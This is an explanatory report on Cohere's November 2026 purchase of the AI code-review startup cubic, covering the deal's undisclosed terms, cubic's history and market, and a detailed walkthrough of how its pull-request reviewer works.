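# Cohere's acquisition of the AI code review startup cubic

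## Background on code review, Cohere and sovereign AI

On 13 November 2026 Cohere, a Canadian company that develops AI models for businesses and governments, announced in a post that it had bought cubic, a London startup whose software uses AI to check changes to code. In the same post, Cohere said it had completed its purchase of AISLE, a Czech cybersecurity company. Cohere gave no financial terms for either deal, according to *Cohere buys AI code review startup Cubic as acquisition spree continues* (Scott, 2026).

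cubic's product belongs to one step in the making of software, code review. Programmers use the term for checking a proposed change for bugs, security flaws and poor design before it becomes part of the program.

### From branch to merge

Suppose a programmer at an online shop wants to let customers use discount codes. The shop keeps its code in a repository, which holds every file of the program and the history of changes to it. The programmer first makes a branch, so that the work doesn't change the main version. GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where many programmers keep their code, defines a branch as a parallel version of the repository. The programmer rewrites one line on the branch and saves the result as a commit, a recorded change with its own identifier, author and date.

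Next the programmer opens a pull request (PR), a set of proposed code changes that others can inspect before anyone merges it into the main code. Reviewers spend most of their time on the diff, the lines that the pull request adds and deletes. Here it is short:

```
- total = price * quantity
+ total = price * quantity - discount
```

The minus sign marks the old line and the plus sign the new one. Colleagues comment on particular lines, and the programmer replies or commits a revised version. Meanwhile, automated checks build the program to confirm that the computer can still assemble it, and run tests that compare the code's results on known cases with the expected ones. GitHub's *About pull requests* describes a PR page that shows all of this, including a box that shows whether a required review or check is still missing. Once nothing is missing, someone merges the pull request, and the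 new line becomes part of the main branch.

Companies set their own rules for that last step. At Google, a reviewer approves a change by marking it "looks good to me". One approval is enough by default, though the author must also resolve every comment.

Pull requests also serve purposes other than catching mistakes. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (Treude and Baltes, 2026) distinguishes five roles. A pull request groups changes that a team tests and merges together, gives reviewers a place to inspect them, records why someone made them, records who proposed and approved them, and lets people without permission to alter a project offer a contribution. Software that reads diffs can help with the inspection, but it helps much less with determining who is responsible for a change that goes wrong.

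### What people, rules and AI models can catch

Google's guidelines list design, functionality and complexity among the things human reviewers should consider in a change, according to freeCodeCamp's *What Google Taught Me About Code Reviews*. For the discount line, the design question is whether the calculation belongs in this file or in a library that the whole shop shares. Complexity is hardly an issue in a single line. The problem is functionality, because if a customer applies a €20 discount to a €15 basket, the total is minus €5. The line is valid code, and a reviewer sees the problem only by knowing what the total is for.

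*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) lists knowledge transfer, team awareness and shared ownership of the code among the goals of code review, along with finding defects.

Programmers have for decades used rule-based checkers, which compare code with a fixed list of patterns and report every match. If the same pull request contained a second line that pasted whatever a customer types into the discount box straight into a database command, an attacker could type a command instead of a discount code and read or delete the shop's records. A software flaw that an attacker could exploit in this way is called a vulnerability. A rule can catch this one because it follows a recognisable pattern, and the checker will give the same result each time it reads the same code. It is harder to write a rule for the negative total, because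 some totals, such as refunds, should be negative, and a general-purpose rule cannot distinguish them from errors.

An AI reviewer instead uses a large language model, which reads the diff, often together with the pull request's description and other files from the repository, and writes comments in ordinary language. The model may infer from the variable names and the surrounding checkout code that this particular total should never fall below zero. This flexibility makes the reviewer less predictable. Two runs on the same diff can produce different comments, and some comments will be wrong.

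A problem that a review tool reports is called a finding, and a finding that isn't a real problem is a false positive. For instance, an AI reviewer might warn that the discount could be missing, even though another file rejects empty discount codes before this line runs. Rule-based checkers produce false positives too. Programmers have to spend time disproving each one, and people who see too many tend to stop reading the tool's findings.

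The two methods overlap in practice. CodeRabbit, which also sells AI code review, uses AI agents to look for logic bugs and vulnerabilities, but also for syntax errors, which rules already catch reliably, according to SiliconANGLE's *CodeRabbit bags $143M to help companies get a grip on the explosion* (2026).

### Why review became a bottleneck

For most of the history of software, writing a change took longer than checking it. Coding agents, AI systems that write or change code over several steps with little human input, have changed that. Gergely Orosz, in *The Pulse*, dates the change to January 2026, when directors at software companies began to describe review, rather than coding, as the slow part of their work. Agents created 17 million pull requests on GitHub in March 2026, according to the notes to an interview with GitHub's chief operating officer, Kyle Daigle, on the podcast AI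 & I.

The most detailed measurements come from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a single mid-sized business software firm between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the firm's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. By April 2026 the firm had 3.1 times the volume of pull requests it had in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the load on each reviewer had roughly doubled.

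The firm closed the gap mostly with AI tools. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share with a comment from a human reviewer also fell, from about 39% to about 21%.

It is less clear whether the code got worse. The share of pull requests that undo an earlier change did not rise, and authors were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they do not rule out a gradual one, because these counts miss defects that nobody has noticed yet. The firm also did not limit spending on AI tools, so its results are probably near the upper end of what other companies would see.

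Studies disagree on whether AI use slows the review and merging of code. At the firm that He and colleagues studied, AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merge than other pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month. Faros AI, a company that sells analytics on developers' work, reported that median time in review was 441.5% higher in organisations' periods of heaviest AI use than in their lightest. Treude and Baltes cite that figure but did not reproduce it. In data on public GitHub projects from *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), agent-written pull requests merged faster than human-written ones in every month observed. This may be partly because some were merged without review. Among projects that merge some changes unreviewed, 69% of agents' changes to tests and 25% of their bug fixes skipped review, compared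 with between 8% and 14% of human authors' changes of every type.

Teams that buy an AI reviewer can still struggle to keep up with code reviews. Newman and colleagues surveyed 2,590 developers at a large multinational software company in July and August 2026. Among those who could compare their work with the time before AI-assisted coding, 56% found it harder to keep up with the volume of reviews and 22% found it easier. Most respondents thought AI had improved their own reviewing, with 78% reporting better quality and 68% reporting greater speed. Yet developers who used AI for review had at least as much difficulty keeping up as those who did not, and possibly slightly more, perhaps because developers with heavy review loads are more likely to try the tools. Checking the AI's findings may take up some of the time saved. Of the developers who encountered AI-generated comments on pull requests,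 89% checked whether those comments were valid or relevant. The time an AI reviewer saves therefore depends heavily on how many of its findings are real.

### Cohere and its products

Aidan Gomez, Nick Frosst and Ivan Zhang founded Cohere in Toronto in 2019. Gomez, the chief executive, had earlier co-written "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 Google paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind most large language models. Cohere sells mainly to organisations, and on its website it markets to banks, public bodies, hospitals, telecommunications companies and energy suppliers, among others. Many such customers work under laws or contracts that limit where their data may go.

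According to Sacra's *Cohere*, the company reported 300 customers by October 2026, twenty times as many as a year before. Bell Canada was one of them. In November the company had more than 800 staff and had secured most of a C$7 billion funding round. *Cohere’s Multilingual & Sovereign AI Moat Ahead of a 2026 IPO* (Patience, 2026) puts its annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its continuing contracts, at $240 million in 2025, far below the revenues of its best-known competitors, OpenAI and Anthropic.

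Four products matter most here:

- Command is Cohere's family of generative language models, the part that writes answers and carries out tasks.
- North is a workplace platform on which employees use AI agents, search and automation.
- Compass is a search system for a company's own information.
- Model Vault is a service for running Cohere's models on infrastructure reserved for one customer.

North combines Command with Rerank, a model that sorts search results. When an employee asks which contract covers late payment, an ordinary search first collects candidate documents. Rerank then reads the question together with each candidate and moves the most relevant to the top. Command writes an answer from those. Rerank 4, released in December 2025, could read about 50 pages in one pass, enough for a whole contract. Patience argues that this makes invented answers less likely, because the language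 model works from the most relevant text rather than scattered fragments.

Software development was a newer field for Cohere, which describes North Mini Code, a model for coding agents, as its first model for developers. Acquiring cubic gave Cohere a finished product for programmers and the team that builds it.

### Sovereign AI and where software runs

Cohere presents both purchases as part of a "sovereign AI" platform. The phrase often refers to a country's ability to develop and run AI without depending on foreign suppliers, but Cohere uses it mainly for the control its customers have, whether they are governments or private companies. In its November announcement, it defined sovereign AI as the ability to use advanced AI while keeping "ownership of their data, infrastructure, and operations". A month earlier, in its press release on AISLE, Cohere said such a platform combines AI models,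 applications built on agents, secure infrastructure and security tools. Customers' control is still limited, because they depend on Cohere to train the models and provide new versions.

How much control a customer has depends largely on where the software runs. Suppose an AI model reviews the shop's discount line from the earlier example.

With a public cloud service, the shop sends its code over the internet to the provider's machines, which handle requests from many customers. The shop has nothing to install, but its code leaves its network, and the shop must rely on the provider's contract and security to protect that code. Patience writes that regulated industries have been reluctant to use shared services such as OpenAI's.

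A private cloud is a part of a cloud company's data centre reserved for one customer, with network barriers that stop other customers from reaching the code there. The cloud company usually still owns the machines. Model Vault can run in a private cloud or on a customer's own hardware. Patience says that with this setup, sensitive information never leaves the organisation's secure network. For a private cloud, that is true only if rented machines count as part of the network.

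A customer that runs the model "on-premises", meaning on its own servers, also controls the hardware. Its code can then stay in the building while the model processes it. But the customer has to buy suitable chips, install each update and employ people who can keep the system running.

An air-gapped network has no connection to the internet. Military and intelligence agencies use such networks, as do some operators of critical infrastructure. Staff typically carry updates in on physical media. A review tool that sends each diff to a model outside the network cannot work there, so the model has to run inside it, along with the repository and any list of known vulnerabilities the tool consults. Cohere said in its announcement that organisations increasingly need AI in private clouds, on-premises systems and air-gapped environments, but buying cubic does not by itself make cubic's software able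 to run in them.

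## The purchase of cubic and what was disclosed

Cohere announced "the completion of our acquisition of AISLE" but introduced the cubic deal by "welcoming the team behind cubic". Further on, it counted both among "four strategic M&A transactions" (mergers and acquisitions) that it had completed in 2026, which suggests that it bought cubic as a business rather than only hiring its staff.

Scott, writing for the Canadian technology news site BetaKit, reported that both deals had closed, but was relying on Cohere's post. That post counts four "completed" transactions, including a merger with the German AI company Aleph Alpha that Scott described on the same day as still in its final stages. The cubic deal may well have closed by 13 November, but Cohere's count is weak evidence that it did.

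Cohere had announced its plan to buy AISLE a month earlier, but its post about cubic appears to have been the first public sign of that purchase.

### What "welcoming the team" could mean

The phrase confirms that people from cubic are joining Cohere, but it fits several kinds of deal, with different consequences for cubic's customers.

If Cohere bought cubic's shares, cubic is still the same company under a new owner, so its contracts normally continue, although some contracts let a customer leave when the owner changes. If Cohere bought only assets, such as the code and the brand, it also has to take over the customer contracts, and some customers may have to agree. AI companies sometimes hire a startup's staff and license its technology instead, which can leave nobody to maintain the old product.

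Scott's report does not identify the kind of deal. For example, n8n, a workflow automation company, uses cubic, and the kind of deal determines which company is now responsible for handling n8n's code and whether anyone had to ask n8n first.

### From mrge to cubic

Allis Yao and Paul Sanglé-Ferrière started the company in 2025 under the name mrge. Yao had led engineering teams at Instagram and Meta, according to *cubic ships code 60x faster with Claude*, a customer story by Claude's developer, Anthropic. Sanglé-Ferrière had founded two companies and worked as a machine learning engineer and product manager at the email security company Tessian, according to *cubic*, a page on the job site Zero G Talent.

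The company joined the spring 2025 group at Y Combinator, an American programme that invests in very young startups and advises them for a few months. On 15 April 2025 the founders presented their product on Hacker News, Y Combinator's discussion site for programmers. In that post, mrge's *Launch HN* (2025), they said that code review had become the biggest bottleneck at the startup where they had worked together, especially once they used AI to write more of their code, and that they were approving changes they did not deeply understand.

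Their early users were the scheduling company Cal.com, n8n, and Better Auth, which makes open-source login software. The product was free at first. In the discussion under mrge's *Launch HN* post, Yao said the company would soon charge $20 to $30 a month for each active user, but the founders planned to keep it free for open-source projects.

The company changed its name from mrge to cubic within weeks. In May 2025 its home page carried the same testimonial from Better Auth's Bereket Engida twice, once praising mrge and once praising cubic. By then cubic charged $30 per developer per month for unlimited AI reviews.

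In January 2026 the company released cubic 2.0, with a rebuilt review engine. In its Product Hunt launch notice, *cubic 2.0*, it said that more than 100 organisations used the product, including the note-taking company Granola and some Linux Foundation projects. A few months later it put the number at "hundreds of companies" on its customer page, *The teams we empower*, but did not say how many of them paid.

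*A YC Startup Just Beat Claude Code, Cursor, and Gemini* (Dominguez, 2026), a newsletter article from April, contains the only public revenue figure. It reported that cubic had grown from nothing to $1 million in annual recurring revenue in under a year and had more than 250,000 repositories under review. Dominguez gives no source for the revenue figure, and the newsletter promotes cubic's product, so the figure probably came from the company. It is plausible, since $1 million a year would take about 2,800 developers paying $30 a month. The repository count is a poor guide to sales because cubic also reviews open-source projects for free.

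Even if the figure is right, cubic's revenue was less than half a percent of Cohere's in 2025, so Cohere is unlikely to have bought cubic for its sales.

The funding records are sparse too. VCBacked's *cubic*, an entry in a startup database, lists $500,000 in total funding, raised in June 2025, with Y Combinator as an investor. NeuronFeed, a directory of AI products, lists about the same total but adds two more investors, 468 Capital and Batch Ventures. Y Combinator's standard investment is $500,000, so if the other two firms also invested, the total is higher than either database shows.

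### The market cubic was selling into

cubic had far less money than its main competitors. CodeRabbit, founded in early 2023, had raised $88 million by September 2025, when investors valued it at about $550 million, according to Sacra. It raised another $143 million in August 2026.

Companies that build AI models or coding agents compete in cubic's market. Dominguez reproduces a chart from a test of AI reviewers in which cubic came first. The chart also includes Anthropic's Claude Code, Google's Gemini, and BugBot, which is made by the code editor company Cursor. OpenAI has a product for securing code, Codex Security Cloud. These companies can include review in a product that customers already pay for, whereas cubic had to persuade each team to buy a separate one.

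Anthropic was also cubic's supplier. The founders chose its Claude Sonnet 4 model for their reviewer in 2025, partly because they found that the model's stated confidence reliably indicated whether it was right. This meant that cubic paid a competitor for each review, while Anthropic could offer its own reviewer without paying that markup.

Customers can change tools fairly easily, because a team can usually install a second review tool on GitHub without removing the first. Yao told Anthropic that cubic encouraged prospective customers to compare it with competitors during a two-week free trial. One team in the Hacker News discussion had already moved from CodeRabbit to mrge.

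The same ease worked against cubic. Y Combinator's *Stage* describes another review startup that names engineers at n8n and at Legora, a legal AI company, among its users. Both companies also appear in cubic's customer stories. In autumn 2026 cubic changed its pull request page to collapse comments from other bots, including summaries from other code review tools, which suggests that some customers were using several at once. A well-known company's appearance on a customer list therefore does not show that it depends on the product.

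Cubic's pricing had also become more complicated by November 2026. Its Pro plan included 80,000 reviewed lines per developer per billing period, and a new plan, Max, doubled that allowance for $200 per developer per month. Such limits protect a company whose costs rise with every line its model reads. They also suit teams whose coding agents open many of the pull requests. Cubic doesn't require a paid seat for a bot, but the bot's pull requests count against the team's shared allowance.

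The closest comparable sale is Graphite's. Cursor announced in December 2025 that it was buying the five-year-old startup, which also sold code review tools. Nolan (2025), in *Cursor acquires code review startup Graphite as AI coding competition heats up*, reported that Cursor would pay in cash and equity. The companies did not disclose the price, but according to Data Phoenix, Axios reported that it exceeded Graphite's $290 million valuation from earlier that year. SiliconANGLE's *Cursor acquires AI code review startup Graphite* (2025) reports that Graphite had raised more than $50 million from backers including Figma Ventures and a fund backed by Anthropic.

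Cursor's editor helps programmers write code faster, and Graphite's chief executive, Merrill Lutsky, argued that human review was becoming the bottleneck. Cursor therefore had an interest in buying Graphite to remove that bottleneck. Cohere had a much smaller coding business to protect when it bought cubic.

### Reasons to sell and reasons to stay independent

cubic's founders have not explained in any of these sources why they sold, but the company's early history points to one reason. Large organisations were asking for things that a very small team would struggle to provide. When mrge launched, one Hacker News user asked whether its cloud-only design ignored the larger teams most likely to worry about privacy. Sanglé-Ferrière replied that a version customers could host themselves was likely as the company grew. Another user pointed out that a company holding constantly updated copies of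 its customers' source code is an attractive target for attackers. At that point mrge had only just begun the process for SOC 2, a widely used audit of a company's security controls.

A third user, who worked in security, advised against installing mrge because it asked for permission to act on behalf of a project's maintainers. Yao answered that the product needed the permission so users could merge code or accept a suggested fix with one click.

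Cohere already sells to banks and public bodies and has staff who install software on customers' own servers. Joining it could give cubic access to buyers who would hesitate to send their code to a startup. But staying independent would not have ruled those buyers out. Qodo, another company selling AI code review, offers its enterprise customers on-premises and air-gapped installation. The startup cubic probably lacked money and people, and it could have tried to raise the money from investors.

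cubic had good reasons to try staying independent. CodeRabbit's August funding round showed that investors were still willing to put large sums into an independent review company, and cubic had a fast-growing product and a first place in a public test. An independent reviewer can also switch to whichever company's model finds the most bugs that month, while one owned by a model developer may come under pressure to use its owner's models. This matters more for cubic than it would for most startups because Cohere is fairly new to models for code.

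However, cubic's lead in the test might not have lasted, and its competitors there had far larger budgets. If Anthropic or Google had improved its reviewer enough to satisfy most teams, cubic could have lost customers as quickly as it had gained them. Selling while cubic was ahead gave the founders and their investors an assured return, though perhaps a much smaller one than Graphite's owners received.

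### Price, people and the future of the product

Whether the purchase was a good bargain depends on the undisclosed price. Graphite's valuation is little help in estimating it, because Graphite was older and had raised about a hundred times as much as the databases record for cubic. It is also not public whether Cohere paid in cash or in its own shares. If it paid in shares, the deal's worth to cubic's owners depends on Cohere's future value.

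The number of cubic employees who moved to Cohere is also unknown. Scott reports that AISLE brought 50 staff but gives no figure for cubic. Y Combinator's *Jobs at cubic* listed a team of three in April 2026. The company was then advertising for a "founding product engineer" in London, offering £70,000 to £120,000 a year and 0.1% to 1% of its shares. Cubic may have hired several people in the seven months before the sale.

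It is not certain that both founders were still at cubic. That page names only Sanglé-Ferrière as a founder, and Product Hunt's *cubic makers* credits Yao with the first launch but not with cubic 2.0. Neither page shows that Yao had left.

No terms for retaining cubic's staff are public. Such terms matter a great deal for a team this small, because if the two or three people who know the review engine best were to leave, Cohere would lose much of what it bought. Buyers often hold back part of the price, or grant shares that staff receive over several years, so that people lose money by leaving early.

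For customers, the most important undisclosed detail is what will happen to the product. Scott writes that, according to Cohere, cubic's team and technology will help Cohere's own engineers find vulnerabilities, improve their code and work faster. The team will also set up a "secure coding vertical" inside the company. Cohere could do all of this without continuing to sell cubic.

Closing the product would have a precedent. In May 2025 Cohere bought Ottogrid, a Vancouver product for automating market research. Wiggers (2025) reported in *AI startup Cohere acquires Ottogrid, a platform for conducting market research* that, according to co-founder Sully Omarr, Ottogrid would shut down, with "ample notice" and a reasonable transition period for customers. Cohere planned to build Ottogrid's smart tables into North, according to Vancouver Tech Journal (2025). By contrast, when Cursor bought Graphite,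 Graphite was to keep its own brand.

So far cubic looks more like Graphite. On 23 November, ten days after the announcement, cubic's billing guide still offered a seven-day free trial, a free plan with 20 AI reviews a month, a Pro plan at $99 per seat, and annual subscriptions at a 20% discount. The guide did not mention Cohere. A company about to close its product would have good reason to stop selling annual subscriptions, although cubic may not have had time to update the guide in ten days. Cohere had made no public commitment to keep the product running for the full year that a new annual subscription would cover.

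## How cubic reviews a pull request

Whenever someone opens a pull request on GitHub, cubic starts a review. Most public information about how it works comes from the company's documentation, including *AI review usage and limits*. The stored copy of the documentation dates from 24 October 2026, about three weeks before the announcement, so it describes the product before the sale.

Suppose the online shop from the earlier example keeps its code in two repositories. The first, shop-api, calculates prices. The second, shop-web, contains the checkout page that customers see. When a customer opens the basket, the page asks shop-api for the price through an API (application programming interface), an agreed format in which one program requests data from another. The reply contains a field named `total`. To let the page show the discount separately, a programmer changes the reply:

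```
- return { total: total }
+ return { discount: discount, amount_due: total }
```

The programmer also updates the tests in shop-api to expect the new names, so every automated check passes. But the checkout page still looks for `total`, and once this change goes live, customers will see a blank where the price should be. The diff doesn't show the problem, because the code that will break is in the other repository.

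### From notification to comment

The shop first installs cubic's GitHub app on the repositories it wants reviewed. When the programmer opens the pull request, GitHub sends cubic a webhook, an automatic message describing the event. cubic starts a new container, a temporary environment that isolates this review from others. AI models from outside companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic then process the diff and any other code needed to understand it. Finally, cubic posts the resulting comments on the pull request.

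All of this depends on GitHub. Three days after the sale became public, cubic still did not support GitLab or Bitbucket, the main alternatives.

The models can read code outside the diff. Sanglé-Ferrière told Anthropic that cubic gives the model the equivalent of a human reviewer's editor, with tools for navigating the codebase. A model reviewing the shop's change can therefore search shop-api for other code that uses `total` and read it before commenting. cubic uses different models for different parts of a review, but its documentation does not specify which model handles each part.

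Each comment has a priority, from P0 for critical problems to P3 for minor ones. A team can set the reviewer's sensitivity to low, medium or high, and cubic discards some comments before anyone sees them. According to cubic, even the high setting discarded valid comments about naming and readability until the company changed it to keep more of them. When a team regularly leaves most comments on a repository unaddressed, cubic suggests lowering the sensitivity. The tool also limits the number of comments beside individual lines, so it may not post every problem it finds.

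By default, cubic skips draft pull requests, which authors use for unfinished work. A team can also exclude pull requests by label, title or branch, and can exclude particular files, such as automatically generated code. Anyone can comment to request a review of an excluded pull request, but cubic will still skip the excluded files.

cubic also has its own page for people who review the change themselves. GitHub lists files alphabetically, whereas cubic groups related files and puts the central change first, with a short explanation of each group. In the shop's pull request, the new reply would come before its tests. In fact, cubic now hides test files until the reviewer asks for them. This makes a large change easier to read, but here the edited tests are a useful warning, since they show that the programmer had to change what other code should expect.

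### What the models read besides the diff

cubic looks for files in the repository that explain the project. These include the README, which introduces it, and AGENTS.md, a file in which many teams write instructions for coding agents. cubic also reads instruction files meant for other tools, among them Claude Code, GitHub Copilot and its competitor CodeRabbit. If the shop's programmers have written in AGENTS.md that all prices are in cents, a model has a better chance of noticing a discount in euros.

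Such files give cubic background, and it does not enforce every sentence in them as a rule. An outdated file can lead cubic to flag correct code, for example if the shop switched from cents to euros last year and nobody updated AGENTS.md.

Language models learn from data that is often months old, so they may recommend a function that a library's developers have since removed. To avoid this, cubic detects which common libraries and versions a project uses, and can check its suggestions against their current documentation. If it detects the wrong version, the team can correct it in the settings.

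cubic can also compare a change with the task it is supposed to complete. Many teams describe each task as an "issue" in a tracker such as Jira, Linear, Asana or GitHub Issues. The programmer can usually connect one by putting its identifier in the pull request's title. For GitHub Issues, cubic uses the issue that the pull request will close. It then extracts the requirements from the issue's description and adds a table to the review showing which ones the change meets.

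Suppose the shop's issue lists three acceptance criteria, the conditions that finished work must satisfy:

- The basket reply includes the discount.
- The amount due never falls below zero.
- The checkout page shows the discount.

The programmer has met the first. The second would help cubic catch the negative total from the earlier example, because the model wouldn't have to infer the rule from the code. The third is harder to judge, because the analysis covers only files changed in this pull request and the checkout page is in shop-web, so cubic might mark it as missing even if a colleague has already done the work there.

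The comparison also depends on how well the issue is written. A request like "Make the form work better" gives cubic nothing to test, and if an issue has no description or requirements, the analysis doesn't run. Text from an issue can end up in a review comment, so cubic advises teams not to connect a tracker if they are worried about exposing sensitive material such as customer names, particularly on open-source projects. Teams can also give cubic design documents and other pages from Notion or Confluence.

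### How cubic checks a second repository

To catch the blank price, cubic needs to read shop-web. Someone at the shop has to link the two repositories in cubic's settings in advance and write up to 80 words of guidance about what they share, such as "shop-web displays the basket reply from shop-api. Renaming or removing a field needs a matching change in shop-web."

For each pull request, cubic uses this guidance and the list of changed files to decide whether the linked repository is relevant. Renaming a field in shop-api makes shop-web relevant, but correcting a comment would not. The model should then open shop-web, find the checkout code that reads `total`, and comment on the shop-api pull request, citing the affected file. The link works both ways, so a change to shop-web can also lead cubic to check shop-api.

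cubic warns that vague guidance, such as writing only that two repositories are related, may lead the reviewer to skip the second one or check it too often. A missing link is a bigger problem. If the shop also has a mobile app in a third repository that nobody has linked, this check will not cover it. The feature is therefore most useful for connections the team already knows about, although forgotten ones are more likely to surprise programmers.

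Cross-repository review is available on every plan. Each repository can link to up to five others, up from three, and larger customers can ask for more. Linked repositories must belong to the same GitHub installation of cubic, so cubic can't check an outside company's code that uses the customer's API.

Fixing the problem may take a second pull request. A colleague could open one that changes shop-web to read `amount_due`, and the programmer could mention it in the description of the first. Once a commit in the second pull request fixes the problem, cubic edits its original comment to name that commit. The team still has to release the two changes in a safe order. If the new shop-api goes live an hour before the new shop-web, customers will see a blank price for that hour.

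### What happens after the first review

The programmer could avoid that hour by keeping `total` in the reply alongside the new fields until shop-web is ready. If the programmer pushes a second commit that does this, cubic by default reviews only the new changes and comments only on new problems, so people don't have to read the same findings after every commit.

cubic also checks whether the commit has fixed earlier findings. If it concludes that one is fixed, it marks the discussion thread on GitHub as resolved, a setting that is on by default for new customers. The company acknowledges that its detection of fixes can be wrong. A mistake here matters because GitHub collapses resolved threads, which makes a problem that is still present easier to overlook.

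Incremental review can miss code when programmers rewrite a branch's history, for instance to combine several small commits into one, and then "force-push" the new version to replace the old history on GitHub. cubic tries to compare the rewritten branch with a version it has already reviewed. If it cannot do so safely, or if the rewrite includes an unsupported change such as a renamed file, it skips the review instead of starting over. cubic will still review ordinary commits that follow, but the skipped code can stay unreviewed until someone requests a full review.

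Anyone can also comment to request another review of the whole pull request. The comment can include directions for that review, such as "focus on what happens when the discount is larger than the basket". These directions do not change the repository's settings.

### How feedback becomes a learning

Suppose that a week later another programmer adds a `currency` field to the basket reply, and cubic warns that this could break shop-web. The programmer answers that the checkout page ignores fields it doesn't recognise, so adding fields is safe and only renaming or removing them causes problems. This rule applies to future changes, so cubic can store it as a "learning".

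cubic compares such feedback with the learnings it already has. It may create a new one, add an exception to an existing one, delete one that is out of date, or leave everything as it is because an existing learning already covers the point. Here it might store "flag changes to fields in API replies", with a section headed "Do not apply when" that exempts added fields. A request to rename one variable in one pull request would not become a learning, and neither would "thanks".

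Every week, cubic checks its stored learnings, combines duplicates and archives learnings that no longer improve its reviews, so that they stop affecting them. It keeps learnings that need more evidence.

This process can carry a programmer's mistake into later reviews. If the programmer is wrong, and an old version of the checkout page crashes when it receives an unfamiliar field, cubic may not flag the problem the next time someone adds one. Only feedback from members of the repository can create learnings, so outsiders can't train the reviewer. Team members can read, edit and delete learnings in cubic's settings, but someone has to notice a bad one first.

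New customers can import learnings from another review tool, including CodeRabbit, which makes switching easier. They can also choose up to five senior reviewers, and cubic will search their past comments for rules they consistently enforced. cubic has extended this search from one year of history to as many as four, and it can include people who have left the company. Old comments may preserve useful knowledge, but some will describe code that has since changed.

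cubic's privacy statement does not quite match this feature. It tells customers that the reviewer learns only from feedback addressed directly to it, yet the senior reviewers wrote their old comments for colleagues.

### Custom agents for a team's own rules

Learnings develop from feedback, but a team that already knows what it wants to enforce can write a custom agent, which is mostly a plain-language rule that cubic applies during reviews. The shop might name one "Protect the basket reply" and write: "Flag any change that renames or removes a field in an API reply, unless the old field remains available."

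With that rule, cubic could flag the removal of `total` as risky even if nobody had linked shop-web, though it couldn't identify which file would break. When a custom agent produces a finding, the comment names the agent, so the team can see which rule to adjust if the findings are poor.

Unlike a rule-based checker, a language model can handle a condition such as "unless the old field remains available" without someone programming every case. But cubic warns that custom agents can raise false positives and miss violations. It recommends them for business logic and team conventions, which conventional checkers don't cover. Once an agent has at least five findings with a known outcome, cubic's analytics page shows a warning beside it if the team has fixed fewer than half of its findings.

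A team can restrict an agent to certain files or repositories. It can also link the agent to a document in the repository, such as a style guide, so programmers don't have to maintain the same rule in two places. The instructions and linked documents share a limit of 10,000 characters, and cubic ignores any text beyond that, which may include the end of a long style guide.

cubic reads linked documents from the newest commit in the pull request. This means that if a programmer loosens the style guide and breaks the old version in the same pull request, cubic applies the looser version. The settings file, cubic.yaml, is safer in this respect because cubic takes it only from the default branch, usually the main version of the code. A short rule written there can't be changed by the pull request it is meant to check.

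On the standard limits, each repository can run five custom agents, or 15 on plans that include whole-codebase scans.

### Ultrareview for risky changes

A mistake in the basket reply could stop the shop from selling anything, so the programmer might want a more thorough check. They can comment `@cubic-dev-ai ultrareview` to start an ultrareview, which makes several passes over the change with cubic's most capable models. This takes about 9 minutes according to the documentation page about the feature, but about 30 according to the settings guide. One of these figures is probably out of date, but neither page indicates which.

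By default, someone has to request an Ultrareview. A team can instead have cubic start one whenever a pull request changes certain files, or let an AI system judge which changes are risky enough. Cubic's list of high-risk areas includes payments and public APIs, so the shop's change has a good chance of qualifying. If the risk is unclear, the change gets a standard review.

cubic has made this automatic selection stricter. It used to choose more than a third of pull requests and now chooses the riskiest 15%. The change saves customers money, since each line in an Ultrareview uses three times as much of their allowance, but some changes that would once have received the deeper check now don't.

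Automatic Ultrareviews start only when an author opens a pull request or marks a draft as ready. Later commits get a standard review, even if they add risky code, unless someone requests an Ultrareview.

### Whole-codebase scans and local reviews

A pull request review focuses on new code, but the shop may have written much of its code before it installed cubic. For example, a bug in the gift voucher code it wrote two years ago might let a €20 voucher reduce the total of a €15 basket below zero. If no new pull request touches that code, an ordinary review is unlikely to find the bug.

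In a codebase scan, cubic first maps the repository and, if necessary, writes a wiki that explains how the product works. It then runs thousands of AI agents in parallel, along with conventional analysis tools. When an agent flags a possible bug, it follows the data through other files to check whether the problem can occur. cubic removes duplicate findings and scores the rest by severity and confidence. The agents also look for passwords left in the code, known vulnerabilities in libraries, and insecure server settings.

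The first scan takes two to six hours for a small repository and up to two days for a large one. Later scheduled scans focus on what has changed since the last successful scan, so they are less likely to catch old bugs that the first scan missed.

Customers can also connect cubic to services that record errors in running software. cubic added support for PostHog, then Sentry and Datadog. If the shop's code logs a message whenever a total is negative, cubic can search for that message and report how often the voucher bug has affected real baskets. Such messages are stronger evidence than a model's opinion that the code looks wrong, but finding none proves little, because the code may not log the problem.

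In October 2026, scans were still in beta, and customers had to request access. The two more expensive plans, Pro and Max, included scans of up to three repositories in any 90-day period.

Before opening a pull request, programmers can run `cubic review` in a terminal to have cubic's command-line tool check changes on their own computer. The tool applies the team's learnings and custom agents, but uses a different model and process that are faster and less thorough. cubic describes the pull request review as the final check. The shop's programmer might catch the negative total this way, but the tool might not detect the missing field in shop-web, because the documentation describes cross-repository checks only for pull requests.

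By default, the tool uses a model that cubic provides. Programmers who already pay for ChatGPT or Claude Code can connect their subscription and use its models instead. A team can also run the tool automatically as a step in its own build system. The step fails if the tool finds any issue, unless the team chooses otherwise.

### Limits and prices

Two limits apply to very large pull requests. If a change contains more than 200 eligible files, cubic reviews only up to 200 that it ranks as most important, so a file without comments may not have been reviewed. If a change has more than 50,000 added and deleted lines, not counting files that cubic ignores, cubic doesn't review it, even on request. It responds to such a request by listing the largest files and suggesting excluding generated ones or splitting the change.

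cubic charges for each developer's seat and gives each seat an allowance of reviewed lines, which the whole team shares. Added and deleted lines both count. The surrounding code that a model reads for context does not, so checking shop-web costs the shop nothing extra.

Suppose the complete discount-code change adds 1,000 lines and deletes 200. A standard review uses 1,200 of the 40,000 reviewed lines that come with one seat on the Team plan, or 3%. An Ultrareview counts each line three times, so it uses 3,600, or 9%. If the programmer then pushes a fix that changes 100 lines, the incremental review uses 100 more. A full second review would count the whole diff again.

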